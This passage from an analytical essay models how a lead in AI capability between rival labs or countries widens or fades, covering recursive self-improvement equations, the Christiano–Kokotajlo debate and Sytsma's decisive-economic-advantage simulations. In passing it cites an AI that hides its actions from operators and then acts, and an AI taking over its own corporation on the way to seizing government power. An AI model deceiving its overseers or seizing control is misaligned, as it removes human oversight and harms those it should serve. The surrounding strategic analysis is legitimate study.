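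dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, while ideas get harder to find by a factor of 2^β. The feedback accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3, r is 1.5. Because λ cannot exceed 1 and β is positive, r always stays below 2 in this model.

The derivation assumes that a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI 1 percent more capable at research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat efficiency and capability as separate links in the loop and multiply their strengths. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency made AI only half a percent more capable at research, the same λ and β would give r = 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1. They also expect the strengths to change over time, because human judgment, chips for experiments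 or good data can run short. An r above 1 could last for a while and then drop. If it fell to 1, the gap would stop growing, and if it fell below 1, the gap would start to close. By their rough calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to accelerate by itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

In the growth equation, k = δ × C^λ, where C is research compute. If λ = 0.5, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute has half the leader's k.

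The time lead also doesn't stay constant if compute grows over time. Suppose both projects have the same compute at all times, and its growth doubles their k every year. The follower then passes each level with more chips than the leader had at that level, and a three-month lead roughly halves in a year. Gan finds the same effect in a model of a pause, which also lets the follower learn from the leader. In that model, the leader stops advancing while both sides keep adding chips, and the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

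With r = 1, growing compute makes progress accelerate for both projects, but the ratio of their capabilities stays constant because both are growing by the same percentage at any moment. The ratio widens only when a project grows faster *because it is further ahead*. Accelerating AI progress is therefore weak evidence that leads will widen, since the acceleration may come from money and chips going to every laboratory at once.

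### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

With a power of A on the right-hand side, any growth faster than exponential runs into an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of powers. Take

dA/dt = A × log(A)

With A log A, growth is faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite at a finite date because the doubling times shrink too slowly. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before (7 months, then 5, then 3.5, and so on), so infinitely many doublings take 24 months in total. With A log A, the tenth doubling takes roughly a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth roughly a hundredth as long, and these times add up to more than any limit.

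Ord thinks the form is plausible if, for example, A is the number of AI researchers and a larger research community makes each one a little more productive, so that each researcher's contribution rises as the logarithm of A. The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same formula years earlier because it avoids the asymptote. But Ord grants that the form holds only under narrow conditions, and that it would fail if ideas tended to get modestly harder to find.

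The two kinds of growth affect the gap between two projects very differently. Suppose a project with a thousand AI researchers has a doubling time of six months. With r = 1.5, the doubling time would fall to six days by the time it had a million. With A log A, it would fall only to three months, and reaching a million would take about three and a half years. Over those years, a project with a three-month lead would go from having about 1.4 times as many AI researchers as its rival to having twice as many.

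A short lead can become a large gap in capability even if the growth curve has no vertical asymptote. Ord describes monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30, and points out that this pattern has no asymptote, though many would take it for a hyperbola. If it continued, a leader three months ahead would be 23 times as capable as its follower after one year. The gap depends mainly on how many times the leader's capability doubles in three months, not on whether the curve would eventually turn vertical.

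*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that only hyperbolic growth leads to a true singularity. Ord gives counterexamples, such as growth at a rate of A × (log A)², which is faster than any hyperbola and has an asymptote. Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited stretch of a curve can't show whether an asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on the whole curve.

### How many generations fit into three months

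Ord's main result concerns how long each round of improvement takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain sped up research immediately. In reality, people or AIs must design, train, test and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and chain reactions.

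In a model with separate steps, A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit in before it. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that all the generation times add up to a finite total. The gain per step need only be large enough that A keeps growing without bound. In Ord's example, a loop whose nth round takes 1/n as long as the first never reaches infinity in finite time, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. A loop whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first does, even if that round adds only 1/n to A.

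An old toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff meets the condition. In it, AI makes computers faster, and faster computers speed up the AI. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines, months to improve training methods, and seconds to improve scaffolding (the software that wraps around a model). But the very short cycles improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements quickly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise gives software the shortest delays and chip factories the longest, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists training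 time among the things that might hold back a software explosion.

A fixed time lead covers more generations as the loop gets shorter. The table again uses an illustrative rate of improvement, with each generation 20 percent better than the last.

| Generation time | Generations in a three-month lead | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Half | 1 half of the time, 1.2 the other half |
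| Three months | 1 | 1.2 |
| One month | 3 | 1.7 |
| One week | 13 | 11 |
| One day | 91 | 16 million |

If the generation time is longer than the time lead, the two projects often have equally good systems. With a generation time of one week, the leader's system is many generations ahead of the follower's. The last row is probably unrealistic, since no project is likely to get a fifth better every day for three months. But the middle rows only require the improvement loop to shorten from months to weeks, which is a much weaker requirement than an asymptote.

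A minimum generation time also doesn't protect the follower if the gains per generation keep growing. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the leader goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The ratio between the leader and a follower one generation behind grows from 2 to 3, 7, 43 and, after fifteen months, 1,807. The follower falls this far behind even though A never becomes infinite in finite time.

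In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a related limit in a different way. Burtsev uses a reproduction number like the one in epidemiology, which counts how many people each sick person infects. It is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the notation used here it is λ/β, so it passes 1 exactly when r does. A small lead over a rival is one such gain, and on a logarithmic scale it can at most multiply by the reproduction number in each cycle, however much compute the leader adds. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, a 20 percent lead could become a factor of about two within a year. More chips would help beyond that only by shortening the cycle or strengthening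 the feedback.

### Ceilings

Every real process of this sort stops somewhere. A common way to represent a ceiling K is to subtract a term that is tiny at first and dominates near the top:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The result is an S-shaped curve. Two projects on the same curve stay the same time apart, but the follower closes the capability gap as the leader levels off. If capability doubles every month early on, a three-month lead makes the leader 8 times as capable as the follower. That ratio falls to 4.5 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling, 1.8 three months later, and 1.1 three months after that.

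Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases, each affecting the gap differently. While people do the research, growth is exponential and the ratio between the projects is small and steady. As AI takes over and the generation time drops, growth speeds up and the ratio increases. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth may become exponential again at a much faster rate, with the ratio steady at its largest value. Then growth slows as it nears its ceiling, and the follower catches up.

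How long the wide gap lasts depends on how far away the ceiling is. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the level at which the fast phase begins, or about 20 doublings, and the leader starts three months before the follower. With monthly doublings, the leader is about 8 times as capable as the follower for well over a year. With weekly doublings, the leader becomes about 8,000 times as capable but reaches the ceiling in under five months. With daily doublings, the leader reaches the ceiling in three weeks, before the follower has started, and is then a million times as capable for around ten weeks. Faster growth therefore gives the leader a larger advantage but less time to use it. In each case, the follower reaches the ceiling three months after the leader unless the leader stops it.

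The best mathematical argument that a lead would be temporary assumes that both projects level off at the same ceiling. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling. One set by physics or by the limits of silicon chips would be the same for everybody, but one set by training data or by flaws in the AI that began the self-improvement could differ between projects, and then a lead might last. A project that found a new method after its rival had leveled off would also open a new gap.

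A project with weaker feedback also takes longer to catch up. In Burtsev's scenarios, AI reaches a human-level threshold halfway to the ceiling and a superhuman one at 80 percent of the way. With a feedback strength of 6, it crosses them after 8.4 and 11.1 years. With a strength of 3, it takes 12.9 and 24.7 years. If we treat these scenarios as two isolated projects, the weaker one is four and a half years behind at the lower threshold and more than thirteen at the upper one, although both approach the same ceiling. Burtsev chose these strengths to show different patterns and has no data to estimate them.

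### What A measures

In the derivation of r, A is efficiency, so a ratio of 16 means that the leader can run 16 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each as good as before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter, and notes that nobody has yet properly modeled an explosion of intelligence itself. One reason is that there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

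The choice of scale can make the same gap look enormous or trivial. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A player who is 16 times stronger on the basic measure wins 16 games for every loss, but is rated only about 480 points higher. Similarly, as a system approaches 100 percent reliability on a fixed set of tasks, its average time between mistakes can go to infinity. If the leader fails once in 10,000 tasks and the follower once in 100, the leader goes a hundred times longer between failures, but its success rate is less than one percentage point higher. That difference matters a great deal if an AI has to complete a thousand steps without an error, but people would hardly notice it in an AI that answers customers' questions.

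A follower can make up for lower efficiency with more chips, but it may not be able to make up for lower intelligence that way. Because AI labor is C × A, a follower that is 16 times less efficient can match the leader's research workforce by using 16 times as many chips. But if the leader's AI had ideas that no number of weaker copies would ever have, more chips would not help, and the follower might be unable to close even a much smaller gap.

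## How shared ideas shorten a lead

If two projects follow the same growth curve and learn only from their own work, the trailing project stays the same amount of time behind. Real projects also learn from each other by reading the same papers, studying each other's products and hiring each other's staff. Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo have debated for years how this affects a lead. Kokotajlo first claimed that one project could come to dominate even in a slow takeoff, and then found a mistake in his own argument.

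### Runners-up with nearly equal AI

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

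Christiano argues that people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they can make the better one. Somebody will therefore build an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one, and it would already bring almost as much growth and military power. The first project to build the better AI would then face rivals who already have very strong AI. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, reconstructs the rest of the argument as follows: the runners-up can defend themselves fairly well and soon reach the level the leader had, though the leader has moved on by then. Christiano has also pointed out that a human-level AI could not seize every badly protected computer on the Internet if much dumber AIs had already done so.

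Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated Christiano's essay online. Yudkowsky objected that a technology can improve smoothly while its effects jump, and he gave three examples. An hour before physicists had the first critical nuclear pile, they had one that was almost critical. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does from its operators will wait, but one that can hide everything may act. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano's essay had already argued, in response to the point about chimpanzees, that evolution did not select them for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every step, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly.

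The argument about runners-up leaves open who will own the slightly worse AI that comes first. In the nuclear example, the same team built the almost-critical pile and the critical one, in the same squash court. Likewise, the leader may have built the slightly worse AI a month before the better one, while no rival has anything comparable. Runners-up are nearly equal to the leader only if capability rises little in the time that separates the projects, and in an intelligence explosion it might rise a lot. Issawiki describes a mixed scenario in which progress is slow until AI becomes nearly general and then very fast.

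Kokotajlo heard a broader version of the objection. People told him that no project could out-invent the rest of the world combined, that technology would spread through trade and theft, and that coalitions would form against any frontrunner.

### A thirty-year lead, sped up

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He argued that even so, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or a single AI would be able to gain a DSA. His reasoning was roughly this:

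1. Several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. He offers this as an amateur's reading of history, with examples such as new warships that could each have sunk a whole fleet of the old type.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as thirty years was then.
3. Leads of that size are fairly normal in technology, and a leader can keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

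The leader could widen its lead without out-inventing all its rivals combined. Suppose ten projects share 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 30 private ones, and each of the others has 20. Together, the nine followers have 180 private ideas and do far more research than the leader, but each can use only 1,020 ideas, while the leader can use 1,030. The leader therefore improves slightly faster than any single follower, and the gap widens.

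Christiano objected that the followers would sell each other access to their ideas to pay for more research. If all nine shared everything this way, each could use 1,180 ideas, and the leader, with 1,030, would be in last place. Kokotajlo replied that a large trading bloc could hardly keep secrets from one determined company, because somebody in the bloc would always leak or sell them. The leader would then have all 1,210 ideas. He also expected the followers to form two or three coalitions of similar strength instead of uniting.

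Hoarding ideas preserves a lead only if the ideas stay secret and the project's funding lasts. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little during a takeoff, because people would still be working in ordinary institutions on roughly the same Internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

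The argument about money is weaker. A reader noted that if AI made the economy grow that fast, a large share of world output would go into AI research, and no company could keep up for years without selling something. Kokotajlo largely agreed, since investors who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. He suggested that a government could instead fund a secret project by taxing the booming economy.

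He also sketched a possible course for such a takeoff, in which the leading companies stop publishing and leaks and sales shrink a one-year lead to six months. By then, progress is so fast that six months is worth 15 to 150 years at industrial speed. That range is miscalculated, because six months at 10 to 100 times industrial speed is worth 5 to 50 years. The lead therefore passes the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

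### Ideas and years

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He still believed that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He no longer believed that a leader had a good chance of keeping such a lead throughout a slow takeoff, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in clock time.

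Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year. The rival needs three years to catch up. If progress speeds up and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months, even though the leader has kept all of them secret. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 private ideas. Kokotajlo thought that if the leading project produces only a small part of general progress, this would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

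In his model, projects discover ideas and decide whether to hoard or release each one. Every project can use a released idea, but only the discoverer can use a hoarded one unless another project finds it independently. Each project progresses at a speed proportional to the number of ideas it can use.

If no project shares anything, the time lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a highway ramp, one three seconds after the other. Once both reach 30 meters per second, they are 90 meters apart, much farther than on the ramp, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

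In a more realistic case, the leader finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public discoveries. It is as if 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration came from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The effect is easiest to see if the wind provides all the acceleration. Two cars travel nine meters apart at 3 meters per second, so the second is three seconds behind. The wind then brings both up to 30 meters per second. They are still nine meters apart, but the second car is now only 0.3 seconds behind.

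The model also covers cases where only some ideas are public. Public ideas add the same amount to both projects, so only private research can widen the gap. Suppose a constant share h of the leader's progress comes from its own private research. Since a project's research is proportional to the stock of ideas it can use, the gap's percentage growth rate is h times that of the leader's stock. When the leader's stock, and therefore its research speed, has grown by a factor of S, the gap has grown by a factor of S^h.

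The table starts with a lead of 30 ideas, which is three years at 10 ideas a year. The figures are approximate because the conversion from ideas to time treats both projects as equally fast.

| Share of the leader's progress from its own private research | Lead after a tenfold speed-up | Lead after a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 38 ideas, or 4.5 months | 48 ideas, or 17 days |
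| 30 percent | 60 ideas, or 7 months | 120 ideas, or 6 weeks |
| 50 percent | 95 ideas, or 11 months | 300 ideas, or 3.6 months |
| 100 percent | 300 ideas, or 3 years | 3,000 ideas, or 3 years |

Kokotajlo had already judged that other influences on a lead favored the leader on balance. A project that hoards its ideas loses sales, and spies and defectors can still leak them, but a known leader attracts talent and investors more easily and can lobby for regulations that hold back competitors. After also accounting for the automatic shortening of the lead, he concluded that the leader's advantages would have to be "very strong indeed" to keep a lead of years.

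One reader objected that the title claim was still true, because a slow takeoff *can* still lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Kokotajlo agreed, but said the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely a takeoff is spread across projects, the more this shortening of leads hinders any one project from dominating.

### How many ideas dominance takes

Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in years. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and thought there was probably a better model along those lines. His own second step already has this form. If the time lead that dominance requires shrinks in proportion to speed, the required lead in ideas stays fixed. For example, a lead of 300 ideas is 30 years at 10 ideas a year, three years at 100 a year, or 0.3 years at 1,000 a year.

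The original argument therefore still fails if we count in ideas. To reach 300, the leader in the table must produce half of its progress itself in the hundredfold case and all of it in the tenfold case.

The fixed threshold may also be too low. If 1,000 ideas are public, 300 private ones give the leader 30 percent more ideas than a rival who has only the public ones, but if 10,000 are public, the same 300 give the leader only 3 percent more. If power depends on the ratio of the leader's ideas to the rival's, the leader needs more private ideas to keep the same advantage as the public stock grows.

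Kokotajlo thought a takeoff might be uneven enough for the conclusion to hold anyway. He guessed that a corporation would probably get a DSA if 30 percent of the strategically relevant research was happening inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The table doesn't support this, because a 30 percent share gives a lead of at most 120 ideas. But the table assumes that the follower does nearly as much private research as the leader. Suppose the follower does none, and the leader's speed rises from 10 to 1,000 ideas a year over five years. The leader gains about 1,075 ideas, of which about 320 are private. Added to its initial lead of 30, these put it about 350 ahead, which is past the threshold. If its speed rises only to 100 a year, it ends up about 90 ahead. So the guess holds near the top of the 10-to-100 range, and against rivals who discover little for themselves.

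States are a more plausible candidate than companies. Christiano agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead and eventually win a war handily, and he expected this to take less and less time as growth accelerated. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought they disagreed more. A large country avoids two of a company's problems because it begins with a sizable share of the world's research and can pay for secrecy out of taxes. But Christiano's concession is about a power that is already large. Another commenter pointed out that a company spending a billion dollars a year has roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world's income. A thirty-year lead that would be enough for a great power might not be nearly enough for such a company.

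### Leaks at human speed

In the 2021 model, everyone can use a released idea at once. In practice, people have to hear of the idea, understand it and build it into their own systems. Kokotajlo addressed this delay in 2025 while discussing Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* by Tom Davidson, which argues on economic grounds that a leading country might do so.

Kokotajlo argued that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed. If China's AI made progress at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still take about as long as they do today to dissect and copy a new Chinese product, and by then it would be obsolete. Like Bostrom, he expected leaks to stop once AI does the research, and he thought the leader would also use its better AI to defend its computers.

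A delay in using shared ideas can matter as much as hoarding them. Suppose the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, half of them its own, and releases everything. If people at a rival company need seven months to put each released idea to use, the rival stays about 300 ideas behind. If the rival's own AI cuts the delay to three weeks, the gap falls to fewer than 30.

Davidson asked why copying should speed up less than inventing, since the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that he had been imagining a rival with only human engineers, and agreed that if other countries had equally good AI, ideas might spread almost 100 times faster too. The dispute is about rivals whose AI is somewhat worse. Kokotajlo took his estimate from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. When the leader in that scenario improves its algorithms at 100 times the normal pace, a project six months behind does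 not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that such a gap could make copying too slow, but expected followers to have AI about as good as the leader's once the software explosion ended.

So how fast a follower can copy depends on how far behind it is. A follower a few weeks behind has AI good enough to absorb the leader's ideas quickly and stay close, while one far behind absorbs them slowly and falls further back. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strong if the leader already has a long lead when the fast phase begins, and weak otherwise.

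### Channels that stay open

Publications and staff moves shorten a lead mainly while people still do the research. Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them, and every project draws on the same public literature. Kokotajlo is probably right that these channels matter much less once AI does nearly all the work, but the leader will have built its head start during years when the channels were open. If it is a few weeks ahead at that point, even perfect secrecy afterward protects a lead of only a few weeks.

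Selling access is harder for a company to give up. In the 2019 discussion, a reader suggested that a leader could earn money from its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. That solves much of the funding problem, but an advanced AI, unlike a search engine, would do research for its users. Davidson described two closely matched American projects competing for customers. German companies could then rent the best AI in the world and use it to copy American products, which would shorten the delay Kokotajlo relies on. The leader could keep its best system to itself or forbid customers to use it for AI research. Either choice reduces its revenue, and rivals who sell more freely could earn that money and spend it on chips.

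Released models also help followers directly. A rival can pay to use a model and train its own on the answers, and it can learn which approach works from even a public demonstration. Davidson was unsure, but thought that selling OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and publishing about it probably did more to spread the technology than spies and hackers did. A leader can stop releasing models, and in Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario the leading companies go quiet. This would deprive rivals of the clues, but the leader would also lose income and much of the outside talent that visibility attracts.

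### What the toy model can settle

Kokotajlo found his mistake without new data. Once he had defined a project, an idea and a lead, he had to choose between measuring the lead in ideas and measuring it in years, and the model showed that it could grow by one measure while shrinking by the other. Toy models are good for this kind of check and for showing which numbers matter most, here the share of the leader's progress that is its own and the time a rival needs to absorb an idea. They can't establish the values of those numbers. The 10 percent in Kokotajlo's example is an illustration, and the 30 percent is a guess.

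The model also treats all ideas as equally useful. One commenter distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability. Thirty private ideas about how to find submarines might be more useful to a government than 300 scattered across engineering. If so, a leader could fall well short of the threshold and still be dangerous to a nuclear rival.

The result made Kokotajlo uneasy because it seemed to conflict with his view of history, in which the balance of power has often shifted quickly and power has become more concentrated over time. One possible reason for the conflict is that the projects in his model only discover ideas and cannot take control of one another, as he thinks people often do. When he imagines a corporation gaining a decisive strategic advantage, he pictures it taking over the American government through lobbying, activism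 and some underhanded tactics, helped by advanced technology, and usually after its own AI has taken over the corporation. Such a company would need an advantage over the officials and voters it was trying to sway, which is different from a three-year lead over every other laboratory.

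## Economic models of a lead that grows or fades

A country with better AI can also use it in more factories and offices, then spend the extra income on chips and data centers that let it pull further ahead, even while its ideas leak to rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models this loop for two competing economies.

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a state of competition in which economic feedback makes a leader's advantage grow until the follower cannot restore balance. A DEA concerns income, so a country that has one might still be unable to make others obey. Sytsma argues that a DEA could arise without the overwhelming technology that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) requires.

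### Four gaps between two blocs

The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, each of which may be one country or several. It tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap T is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap D is the difference in how much work AI does in their economies, and the hardware gap H is the difference in the chips, data centers and power available to run it. The resulting difference in income per person is the income gap Y.

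Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. With simpler letters than Sytsma's, the equations are:

dT/dt = a × T + p × D

dD/dt = c × D + q × T − b × (D − H)

dH/dt = h × H + m × Y

The numbers a, c and h are the rates at which each gap changes by itself. A rate is negative if the gap fades, as it does when the follower imitates the leader or builds its own data centers. At a rate of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. The rate a can also be positive when better AI speeds up AI research by more than diffusion helps the follower.

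The other letters link the gaps. Running AI on a large scale produces data and experience that improve it (p), and better AI finds more uses (q). A richer bloc builds more hardware (m). The term with b pulls deployment back down, but only when D is larger than H, meaning the leader wants to run more AI than its chips allow. In that case the leader also learns only from the AI it can run, so H replaces D in the first equation.

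Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so adding AI adds labor. If investors react quickly, the income gap is T + D. A leader whose AI is 20 percent better and that has 20 percent more labor, counting people and AI together, then earns 44 percent more per person. If investors react slowly, only 70 percent of T + D shows up in income at first. Slow investment delays the divergence in income but can't prevent it if hardware is plentiful.

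### Growth without self-improvement

Suppose hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, so a and c are both negative. The gaps still grow if

p × q > a × c

The left side multiplies the learning that comes from deployment by the deployment that comes from quality. The right side multiplies the two fading rates. Sytsma calls the resulting loop a development flywheel.

If the technology gap fades at a = −0.15 and the deployment gap at c = −0.20, then a × c = 0.03. When p and q are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is greater than 0.03, so the gaps grow, doubling about every 5.5 years. When both are 0.1, their product is only 0.01, so the gaps shrink by half about every ten years.

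Because these gaps are logarithms, doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader that starts 20 percent ahead is 44 percent ahead after 5.5 years and about twice as far along as the follower after 11. The ratio reaches 18 after 22 years and passes 100 a few years later. A leader that starts only 10 percent ahead follows the same course about five years later. In this model, whether the leader becomes dominant depends on the feedback, and the size of its first lead affects only the timing.

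If a is positive, a larger technology gap makes the gap grow faster. As in Ord's A × log(A) case, the ratio then grows faster than exponentially but does not become infinite in finite time, so Sytsma's "intelligence explosion" is not hyperbolic.

### Hardware as a brake and as a moat

A shortage of chips slows the flywheel, because a leader that can't run more AI can't learn more from running it. But the leader can also spend its extra income on hardware, and a follower with less income cannot match the spending. When hardware is the limit and investors react quickly, the gaps grow without self-improvement if

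p × m > a × (h + m)

Suppose a is again −0.15 and p is still 0.3, but the hardware gap fades at h = −0.20. If m is 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.015, so the gaps grow, though they take about 14 years to double. If m is 0.05, the gaps close. They grow only when m is above about 0.067.

Sytsma matches values of m from 0.003 to 0.1 with annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of a bloc's output, and compares the top of that range to a wartime mobilization. In this example the leader would therefore have to spend almost 7 percent of its output on AI hardware. In late 2025 the world was spending about 0.4 percent of its output on cloud infrastructure.

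Limited hardware can slow even a very strong loop. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, p and q are 0.9 and every gap fades at 0.2 a year. The gaps would double every year with plentiful hardware, but only every four and a half years once hardware is the limit.

### Four thousand simulated rivalries

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing the values at random from wide ranges. Some ranges are based on evidence. For example, the range for deployment draws on how smartphones spread, and the range for hardware draws on how long it takes to build chip factories. There is no precedent for p and q, so Sytsma let them vary from 0 to 1.

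In every run, the leader gets a push in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. At its midpoint, a six-month push makes the leader about 65 percent richer per person than the follower, which means many of the runs do not start from a small lead.

Sytsma counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. This happened in 51 percent of all 4,000 runs, and the share ranged from 39 to 62 percent depending on the length of the push and the speed of investment. In 21 percent of runs the gap was closing. In the remaining 28 percent it was growing but had not reached the threshold after 20 years, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

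A longer push made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month push to 62 percent with a two-year push. The share that converged stayed close to 20 percent throughout, as one would expect if the size of the first lead affects only the timing.

Self-improving technology was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached the threshold. Of the 82 runs that reached it without self-improvement, the hardware loop drove 80 and the flywheel two, because a growing deployment gap soon reaches the hardware limit. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's online summary of the report, gives median times to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without, though the fastest runs took about three years.

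Those periods are long compared with the months that Bostrom and Kokotajlo discuss, because an economy needs time to build things. A laboratory could win or lose a race in AI long before the income gap looks decisive.

### The range that produces the headline

The headline figure depends mostly on a, which determines whether the technology gap tends to grow or shrink on its own. Sytsma drew a from the range −0.30 to 0.50. If a is positive, the gaps diverge, because the technology gap grows at a rate of at least a whatever happens to deployment. Hardware limits don't change this, because the leader's learning from deployment can widen the technology gap but never narrow it.

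Every value in the range was equally likely to be drawn, independently of the other numbers. The positive part of the range covers 0.5 of its 0.8 length, so the draw alone made divergence certain in about 62 percent of the runs, which is most of the 79 percent that diverged.

Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive a, 1,942 (78 percent) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (5 percent) of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative a. Readers who think self-improving technology is less likely than the range implies can reweight these two rates to get a lower overall share.

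| Chance that a is positive | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 13 percent |
| 25 percent | 24 percent |
| 62 percent (Sytsma's range) | 51 percent |

The table keeps the positive values as large as Sytsma's. If they were smaller, fewer runs would reach the threshold in 20 years. Lowering the threshold to 50-fold raises the headline figure by about one percentage point, and changing capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 moves it by less than one, but neither check changes the most important number.

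The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma derives it from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimate of how much automated research could speed up software progress, assuming that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result, 0.53 before rounding, is an amount to add each year to the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's, but the equation uses it as that logarithm's growth rate. The two agree only when the ratio is 2.7. At smaller ratios the equation widens the gap more slowly than the calculation implies, and at larger ratios it widens the gap faster.

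Sytsma rightly presents the simulations as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast, so the 51 percent is not a probability of dominance. The 5 percent may be the most informative result, since it suggests that without self-improving technology an extreme gap requires unusually strong feedback.

### When the follower responds

Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond once the leader was five times as rich per person. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, purchasing rules and lists of trusted vendors to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Each response has a weak, a medium and a strong version.

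| Follower's response | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-improving technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Denial, medium | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Denial, strong | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 percent | 10 percent |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 percent | 15 percent |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 percent | 19 percent |

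Where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if the technology was improving itself and 6.9 years if it was not. If the follower began early, strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-improving cases, about twice as many as if the follower began at the fivefold gap.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* concludes that weak early action beats strong late action, but the results in the full report are more mixed. In runs without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, so strength seems to matter at least as much as timing there.

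The poor results against self-improving technology partly reflect how Sytsma defined the responses. Even strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, while positive values of *a* run up to 0.50, so denial would push *a* below zero in at most about one in eight of the runs where it starts out positive. A response that slowed the leader's research more, such as sabotage, would do better in the same model.

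It is also hard to see how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person could cut off the leader's chips. It would have to control some part of the supply chain that the leader could not replace.

### What the simulations leave out

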